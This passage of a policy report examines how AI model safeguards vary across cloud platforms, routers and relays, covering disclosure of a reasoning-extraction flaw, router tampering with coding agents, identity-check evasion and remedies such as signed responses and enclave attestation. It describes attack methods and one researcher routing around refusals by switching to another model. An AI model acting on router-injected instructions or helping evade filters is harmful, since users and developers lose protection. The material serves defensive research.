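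Researchers also need protection from the companies they test. Many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their disclosure rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI developers should also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, because safety tests often involve requests that the terms of service forbid. A promise from Anthropic wouldn't bind AWS or a router, so someone testing a model through several companies might need permission from each.

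Green ran into some of these controls. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stopped working on his experiments until he uploaded photographs of his driving licence. Even after this check, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code refused to help him look for the models' confidential instructions. He finished the work with Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model that did not refuse.

Retesting the reasoning flaw may now be riskier for outsiders. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic responds to persistent extraction attempts with account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. A researcher who repeats an old attack several hundred times would look much like a distiller. Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but this wouldn't help the researcher, whose requests are real attempts to extract reasoning.

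### Operators who have no reason to repair

Coordinated disclosure relies on the recipient wanting to fix the flaw. Someone who sells a cheap model under an expensive model's name could instead use a private warning to hide the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the shadow APIs during their audit or the follow-up period, because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved or made them unavailable. The team set out to inform the official providers and researchers whose papers had used shadow APIs, and some recipients acknowledged the findings.

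Notifying the sellers would have been hard anyway, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. But keeping the audit secret meant that a seller whose own supplier had swapped the model had no chance to complain to that supplier, and customers went on paying for the wrong model. The secrecy is easier to justify during the measurements than after them.

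The researchers were more careful with the affected papers' authors. They ran new tests instead of repeating particular studies, partly to keep those authors anonymous. They also don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself, since official access can be expensive or unavailable. An author who is warned can repeat the experiments on the official API or add a note to the paper.

Team Cymru scanned the internet for relays and shared their addresses with the affected AI providers. A developer could search its own records for those addresses and close the accounts behind them. Warning the relay operators first would mainly have given them time to move.

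A public list of relay addresses would let companies check whether their employees are sending data to a relay, but it would also help people find relays. Since some relays are private, a developer would need to check its own records before closing accounts.

### When to publish the details

When a flaw exposes users' data, publicizing it can help users in ways that a repair can't. Panfilov and colleagues posted their paper on 10 August. A week later, Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, advised Japanese developers who had published agents' logs to check them for API keys and passwords, and to change any that might have leaked. Panfilov and colleagues go further, advising users to assume that any sensitive information in the reasoning blocks they shared is no longer secret.

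Green's post also advised application developers that, if they pass customers' input to a model, they should make sure customers can't insert their own reasoning blocks into the conversation.

But publishing also helps people who want to exploit a flaw. Panfilov and colleagues built on Green's post and had a working extraction method within about six weeks. They reported it to the developers, but a distiller who made the same progress would have kept it secret. Anthropic describes editing the earlier part of a conversation as a "common and publicly documented technique" for large-scale distillation.

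Delaying Green's post would have reduced this risk only if the companies had used the time to make repairs. Anthropic had seen no security problem to fix, and OpenAI hadn't reproduced his results. Even a 45-day delay would have moved the post only to 13 July, before the researchers reported that the attacks had stopped working.

Secrecy might not have lasted either. Panfilov and colleagues write that many other researchers shared reports of similar techniques after the August paper, but don't say how many of these researchers had found their techniques before it appeared.

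There is a stronger case for delaying public disclosure when a platform lacks a safety filter. Ordinary customers have nothing to change, and people who want restricted answers would learn where to get them if the platform were named. A researcher could announce the gap but withhold the platform's name and the test prompts until a retest shows that the platform has closed it. A deadline would still be useful, because the platform's customers have little reason to complain about a missing filter.

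A warning to users doesn't have to include the method of attack. In July, someone could have advised users to remove reasoning blocks from public transcripts without explaining how to decode them. That advice would have given attackers a hint, but Green's post had already shown that the blocks worked across accounts.

### What a public notice should contain

Anthropic's notice about its conversation check is a useful example. It gives the affected Claude models, the account creation date that determines who is covered, the four platforms where the check applies, and what happens when a check fails. But it omits test results and whether blocks from older models in published transcripts can still be decoded.

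At a minimum, a notice about a gap should cover six things. The right-hand column shows what Panfilov and colleagues have published about the reasoning flaw:

| Item | What the notice should state | The reasoning flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | Each service tested and who runs it | The Anthropic API, the OpenAI API and Google AI Studio |
| Versions | The exact models tested | Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
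| Dates | When the tests, reports, repairs and retests took place | Tests in early July 2026; attacks no longer worked in August; no exact dates for the reports or repairs |
| Tests | What the testers tried, how often, and the results before and after the repair | 120 programming problems for each model before the repair; no number of attempts for the retest |
| Repairs | What changed, on which paths and for which accounts | Stricter checks on blocks, with no breakdown by company |
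| Untested cases | Paths, models and variants that nobody has checked | Blocks moved between the developers' APIs and cloud platforms |

A notice can include all of this and leave out the wording that made a model reveal its reasoning. The developers and a few trusted testers can keep that wording for retests. If one platform is still exposed, whoever writes the notice can say that the repair is incomplete and name the platform later.

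The developer should also update the notice when it releases a new model or a platform starts selling an existing one, and list each addition as untested until someone has checked it.

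## How can a protection be made to hold on every path?

A developer can keep a public notice up to date only if it knows everywhere that companies sell its models. The same list helps it prevent the next gap, because nobody can update or test a service they have forgotten about. Other remedies address other failures, and they depend on different companies:

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Who must act | Main cost |
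|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of paths and versions | A forgotten endpoint keeps an old model or filter | Developer, platforms and routers | Operators reveal how they run their services |
| Simultaneous rollout | People move to the path that hasn't changed yet | Developer and every operator | A faulty update affects all customers at once |
| One enforcement point near the model | Operators run different filters | Whoever runs the model | Less privacy and more outages |
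| Contractual minimum safeguards | An operator has no duty to update | Developer and authorised sellers | Small hosts may drop out |
| Retirement of old versions | Customers stay on a less protected model | Whoever serves the old version | Customers' software may break |
| Customer identification | Banned or ineligible people come back | Whoever issues the account | Legitimate users lose privacy or access |
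| Retesting after each change | A repair fails or later disappears | Developer and outside testers | Money, and tests that look like misuse |
| Signed responses | An intermediary alters an answer | Developer and customer | New software at both ends |
| Hardware attestation | An intermediary runs different software from what it promised | Router and customer | Slower requests and regular code reviews |

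### Updating all the paths together

For each path, the inventory should record the operator, the model and filter versions, the keys for encrypted reasoning, and the date of the last test. Operators could report the filter versions privately to the developer and trusted testers, because publishing them would show people seeking restricted answers which platform had outdated filters.

Suppose a developer finishes a better biology filter, and it is added to the four paths to the developer's model after 0, 3, 10 and 21 days. The average delay is 8.5 days, but someone who can open an account on any path can avoid the new filter for 21 days. That person can also send the same prompts to a path with the new filter and one without it, and work out from the differences in the responses what the developer has just blocked.

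Switching the filter on everywhere at once prevents this comparison. But if the developer waits for the slowest platform, the gap stays open on every path for 21 days. The developer could instead send platforms the filter in advance and agree on a date to switch it on, while still updating each path as fast as possible in an emergency. Operators can also try the filter on a small share of traffic first to check whether it blocks ordinary requests by mistake.

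### One filter close to the model

If every request passes through the same filter, whichever company sold the access, one platform's protections can't fall behind another's. This is already the case where Anthropic runs the model itself, as on Microsoft Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS would have to call a filter run by Anthropic before releasing each answer.

Bedrock would then depend on two services. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both work 99.8% of the time, and expected downtime doubles from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. AWS could release unfiltered answers during a filter outage, but anyone who noticed the outage could exploit it.

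Customers will probably object more to the loss of privacy. A central filter would send Anthropic text that now stays within AWS, which might include medical records or unreleased source code.

A developer can supply a filter without receiving the text it checks. AWS could run Anthropic's filter on its own servers and set up the model to answer only when the current version of the filter is running. Anthropic would receive the version number and a count of blocked requests. Anthropic still couldn't spot misuse spread over several platforms. To detect it, the companies would have to share some information about customers, but they could limit it to accounts a filter had already flagged.

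### Contracts, old versions and repeat tests

A platform that runs its own filter needs a reason to update it promptly. The developer's contract with the platform can set a deadline for installing fixes, allow unannounced tests, and let the developer suspend sales if a fix is late. It can also require the platform to impose the same terms on routers. Strict terms could leave the market to a few large firms, because large cloud companies have engineers on call who can meet a one-day deadline and a small host may not have that staff.

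The contract also has to define the misuse it forbids. A ban on all distillation would prohibit legitimate work. CNAS notes that developers distil their own models into smaller versions and that OpenAI offers business customers distillation tools. A narrower ban would forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model without the developer's permission.

Contracts can also fix the date when a platform stops selling an old version of a model. Customers need months to test a replacement, but a dangerous gap may need closing within days. If a filter can close the gap, the platform can put one in front of the old model, and customers keep the answers their software expects. If only retraining can close it, the platform must choose between breaking some customers' software and leaving the gap open.

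A new model, a new key or a router's new upstream provider can undo an earlier repair, so somebody has to repeat the audit after any of these changes. Sending 300 harmless test prompts to ten paths every week takes 156,000 requests a year, which a large developer can easily afford. A platform that knows which accounts belong to testers could treat them differently, so some tests should come from accounts it can't recognise.

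### What an identity check can establish

Filters and contracts control what a model may answer. Limits on who may use it depend on knowing who the customer is, but account suppliers pay strangers to pass identity checks on someone else's behalf.

Cheng's *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers* reports interviews with people who did this work in late 2026. One woman used an email address and payment card from brokers to open a Claude account and buy a subscription. She earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account. A student who recruited about 20 people said that some devices required a face check, and that the job ended if the check failed.

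The checks therefore stopped some accounts, but getting past them was cheap. Each job the student arranged paid about $3, split between her and the recruit. At that rate, a relay with 200 accounts could replace all of them for about $600 in recruitment fees, plus the subscriptions. Relays also divide a single subscription's allowance among several customers, according to Lawfare. A check at sign-up can't detect this, so the developer also has to watch for accounts whose use doesn't look like one person's.

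Authorised routers could reveal less about their customers by giving each one a random number and attaching it to all of that customer's requests. If a customer kept asking for dangerous material, the developer could block their number without learning their name, and the router could close their account. A relay could invent a new number for every request, so this works only with routers that want to cooperate.

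Identity checks also shut out people with harmless purposes. In October 2026, many Russian users complained that Anthropic had restricted their accounts and that a Russian passport didn't help them regain access, according to UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude*. Many turned to intermediaries, which may record their conversations. The article reports that Russia had about 50 unofficial sellers by August, up from almost none at the end of 2025, so the market was growing before the October checks.

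Developers can reduce the harm by reserving strict checks for models with unusually dangerous abilities and by letting a university or employer vouch for people who lack suitable documents. Neither measure would help someone in a country where the developer refuses to sell. That exclusion is deliberate, and the developer has to justify the ban itself.

### How provider-signed responses work

A router can change a model's answer before it reaches the customer, even when the customer is permitted and the model is genuine. This matters most for coding agents, which act on the answers they receive.

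Fu and colleagues used a router they controlled to insert 400 malicious instructions in tests of four coding agents. Without extra protection, none of the agents resisted the instructions at any of four levels of subtlety. A list of permitted commands and a review by another language model each helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks. The researchers concluded that the model provider has to guarantee the integrity of its output.

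*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a guarantee from digital signatures. The provider signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Routers often make harmless changes to a response, such as reordering its fields. A signature over the whole response would then fail even though nobody had tampered with it. The researchers therefore sign only the parts that determine what the agent does, namely the tool calls and the reason the model stopped. Before signing, the provider's software puts these into a standard form. It signs:

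b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s identifies the conversation and t identifies the turn within it. The customer's request is q, and c is the part of the response that the agent acts on. The function κ puts each into standard form, and H is a hash function.

Suppose the model tells an agent to run a project's tests, and the router replaces that instruction with one to install a package. A small program on the customer's computer recalculates b from what arrived, finds that it doesn't match the signature, and rejects the response before the agent acts. If the router only changed the spacing, κ gives the same result and the response passes. If the router removes the signature, the program rejects the response because it requires a signature on every response from this provider. The customer must get the public key and this requirement through a channel the router doesn't control.

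The researchers first tested tampering without signatures on a set of programming problems. Of the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the security weakness that the router had added. With signatures, the customer's program rejected every altered response and wrongly rejected none of 694 genuine ones, which puts the 95% upper bound on the false rejection rate at about 0.4%. The median added delay was 2.97 milliseconds, compared with almost 18 seconds for the model's processing.

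These tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay program. They didn't cover streamed answers that a router reassembles, or conversion between different providers' formats. The researchers also ran the signing software themselves, so a developer would still have to add it to its own service.

The signature does not cover ordinary text, so a router could change a written answer, including a refusal, and still pass the check. This version of the scheme would not protect someone who tests a safety filter by reading answers.

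### How hardware attestation works

A signature exposes changes to a response after they happen. Xie and colleagues try to make them impossible by running the part of a router that handles text inside an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Their system, AEGIS, lets the customer check the enclave before sending anything:

1. The router's operator publishes the source code for the enclave and records the release in a public log.
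2. The customer, or a coding agent working for the customer, reviews the code and builds the program from it. The customer keeps a hash of the finished program, called its measurement.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the customer's computer sends the enclave a new random number.
4. The enclave returns a document that the hardware platform has signed. It contains the measurement of the program now running, the random number, and a hash of the certificate that protects the connection.
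5. The customer's program checks the signature and all three values, and sends the prompt only if they are correct.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old document, and the certificate hash shows the document belongs to this connection. The operator's ordinary software still chooses an upstream account and handles billing. It has access to token counts, sizes and timing, but not the text, and it can't send the text to an address outside the enclave's fixed list.

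The researchers tried four kinds of attack, including altered tool calls and stolen credentials. All four succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay code outside an enclave. The delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, which might contain images.

Customers also have to review the code again whenever it changes. To make this practical, the trusted part is kept to 851 lines. In a small trial with ten planted faults, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight, so a customer who relied on the second agent could have approved a faulty router.

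AEGIS also relies on the hardware being secure, and its analysis excludes physical attacks and some indirect ways of reading an enclave's memory. The operator can still block requests. It may also be able to infer part of a conversation from message sizes and timing, and is better placed to do so than an eavesdropper because all the traffic passes through its machines.

A cloud platform could in principle use attestation to prove to a developer that it runs the latest filter, without showing the developer customers' text. But a filter and a large model are far more complicated than a program that only forwards messages, so AEGIS's results don't show how well attestation would work for them.

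### A signed record of the route

AEGIS limits where a router can send a request, but the operator still chooses among the approved providers. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, add a record of that choice. The customer lists the routes it accepts, which one to try first, when the router may switch to another, and how many attempts it may make. The router's operator signs its own list. Software in an enclave then follows only the rules that both allow:

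R = R(customer) ∩ R(operator)

k = min(k(customer), k(operator))

R is the set of permitted routes, and k is the maximum number of attempts. For example, a customer might require provider A first and allow provider B only if A times out. After the answer arrives, the enclave signs a record of every attempt. The customer's software accepts a record that shows a timeout at A followed by success at B, but rejects a record that shows only B.

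If one provider is late with a safety fix, the operator could remove it from the operator's list, and no customer could add it back because a route must be on both lists. A developer could make such removals a condition of selling through the router.

The record also contains the charge, calculated from the token counts the provider reported. If a router inflated those counts on its bill, as some relays may have done, the bill would not match the router's own record.

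On a single computer without an enclave, the system added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time when it handled one request at a time. Its peak capacity was 78.9% of an ordinary gateway's. A version in a real enclave completed 30 live requests, but each request allowed only one route, so the researchers tested switching only between simulated providers.

The record shows which provider the router contacted and which model it asked for. It can't show which model the provider actually ran.

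### Genuine answers from unsafe paths

A restricted answer can reach a customer even when every check passes. Suppose a platform still runs last month's biology filter and the model gives a dangerous answer. The provider signs the tool calls, an attested router forwards the text unchanged, and the record lists the correct route. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless. Attestation also can't show that the person using a valid account has permission to use the model.

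Enclaves and signed responses could even make relays more attractive to customers. A relay operator could use an enclave to assure customers that it doesn't read their prompts, and signed responses could help show that it hadn't swapped the model. Neither would strengthen the developer's limits on who may use the model.

Sealing a router also removes a place to screen for abuse. OpenRouter checks requests for child sexual abuse material, which it couldn't do if it couldn't read them. The check would have to move to the upstream provider or into the enclave, where it would add to the code that customers must review.

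### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give companies that build products on them enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against attack and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explicitly require the same safeguards on every platform, but a developer that knew one platform lacked a filter would find it hard to argue that it had dealt with the risk.

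The Act's term "downstream provider" covers a company that builds a model into its own AI system. A retailer with a customer-service chatbot fits this better than a router that sells access to the bare model. A host that modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but under the European Commission's guidelines the modification would have to use about a third as much computing power as training the original did. Quantising a model would normally use far less.

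The United States has no general federal law that requires the same safeguards on every platform. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Its main duties apply to developers, so a router that only resells access has no matching obligation.

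The federal government can still intervene abruptly, as it did on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal standard for using it. The order shows that officials can get a model withdrawn from every authorised path at once, but it doesn't give companies a rule to follow in advance.

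In their November article on the relay market, Feldman and his co-authors call the resellers' sales to China illegal and argue that the US government already has the tools to act against them. Ordinary fraud law is the clearest example, since it covers accounts opened with stolen cards or false identities. The case is harder if a relay pays for genuine accounts and only breaks the developer's terms. The developer can close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, but breaking its terms is not in itself a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also narrowed the main federal hacking law, ruling that it doesn't cover people who misuse information they were entitled to access.

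Export controls could reach further, but they traditionally cover transfers of goods, software and technical information. It is less settled how they apply to someone who only sends prompts to a model in another country. A new law could require sellers to verify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud companies. This kind of rule would bind authorised platforms much more effectively than it would a seller in Beijing.

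### Keeping hidden reasoning open to examiners

Tying reasoning blocks to their original context protects users' passwords and makes copying harder, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking a model's official summary against its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues could compare Claude's summary with recovered reasoning only because of the flaw they found.

A developer could give approved examiners a separate path that shows the full reasoning for a limited number of requests. The path would need its own entry in the inventory, with named users and regular tests, because anyone who stole an examiner's account could see the reasoning that the other paths hide. If the developer chose all the examiners, it could leave out its critics. An independent body could choose the examiners instead, and the developer could enforce the limits on use.

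### One cloud platform and one relay

The remedies work very differently on Amazon Bedrock, which sells Claude with Anthropic's agreement, and on Poison Claude, the relay that Okta investigated:

| Remedy | Amazon Bedrock | Poison Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | AWS can report its model and filter versions | The operator hides the route from customers and has no reason to report it |
| Rollout and filtering | AWS installs Anthropic's update | Requests get whatever filter the upstream service runs |
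| Contract | Anthropic can negotiate and enforce terms | Anthropic has no reseller agreement to enforce |
| Old versions | AWS can withdraw them | The relay loses them when its suppliers do |
| Identification | AWS knows who holds each account | Only the operator can tell customers apart |
| Retesting | Testers can use ordinary accounts | Testers would have to pay the operator, and the route may change the next day |
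| Attestation | Could help AWS prove which filter it runs | Could reassure customers without making the service authorised |

For Bedrock, Anthropic and AWS could agree on a deadline for updates, report filter versions and let outsiders test the result. The main downsides would be the engineering time and some inconvenience for customers on old versions. Both companies have reasons to cooperate because they want to keep selling the model.

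Poison Claude's operator would lose its business by complying with Anthropic's rules, so useful measures have to cut off its supply of accounts. Poison Claude attributed its low prices to free credit on Bedrock accounts. Lenhard, who worked on a gateway for AI models, also describes people opening accounts in bulk to collect free credit. AWS could offer less credit to new customers or release it gradually, though this would make it harder for students and small companies to try the models. AWS and Anthropic could also share signs of fraud and close linked accounts all at once, so that Poison Claude couldn't replace them one at a time.

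If Poison Claude did send requests through Bedrock, a better filter there would also screen its customers' prompts. But AWS would have to close the accounts, since it issued them.
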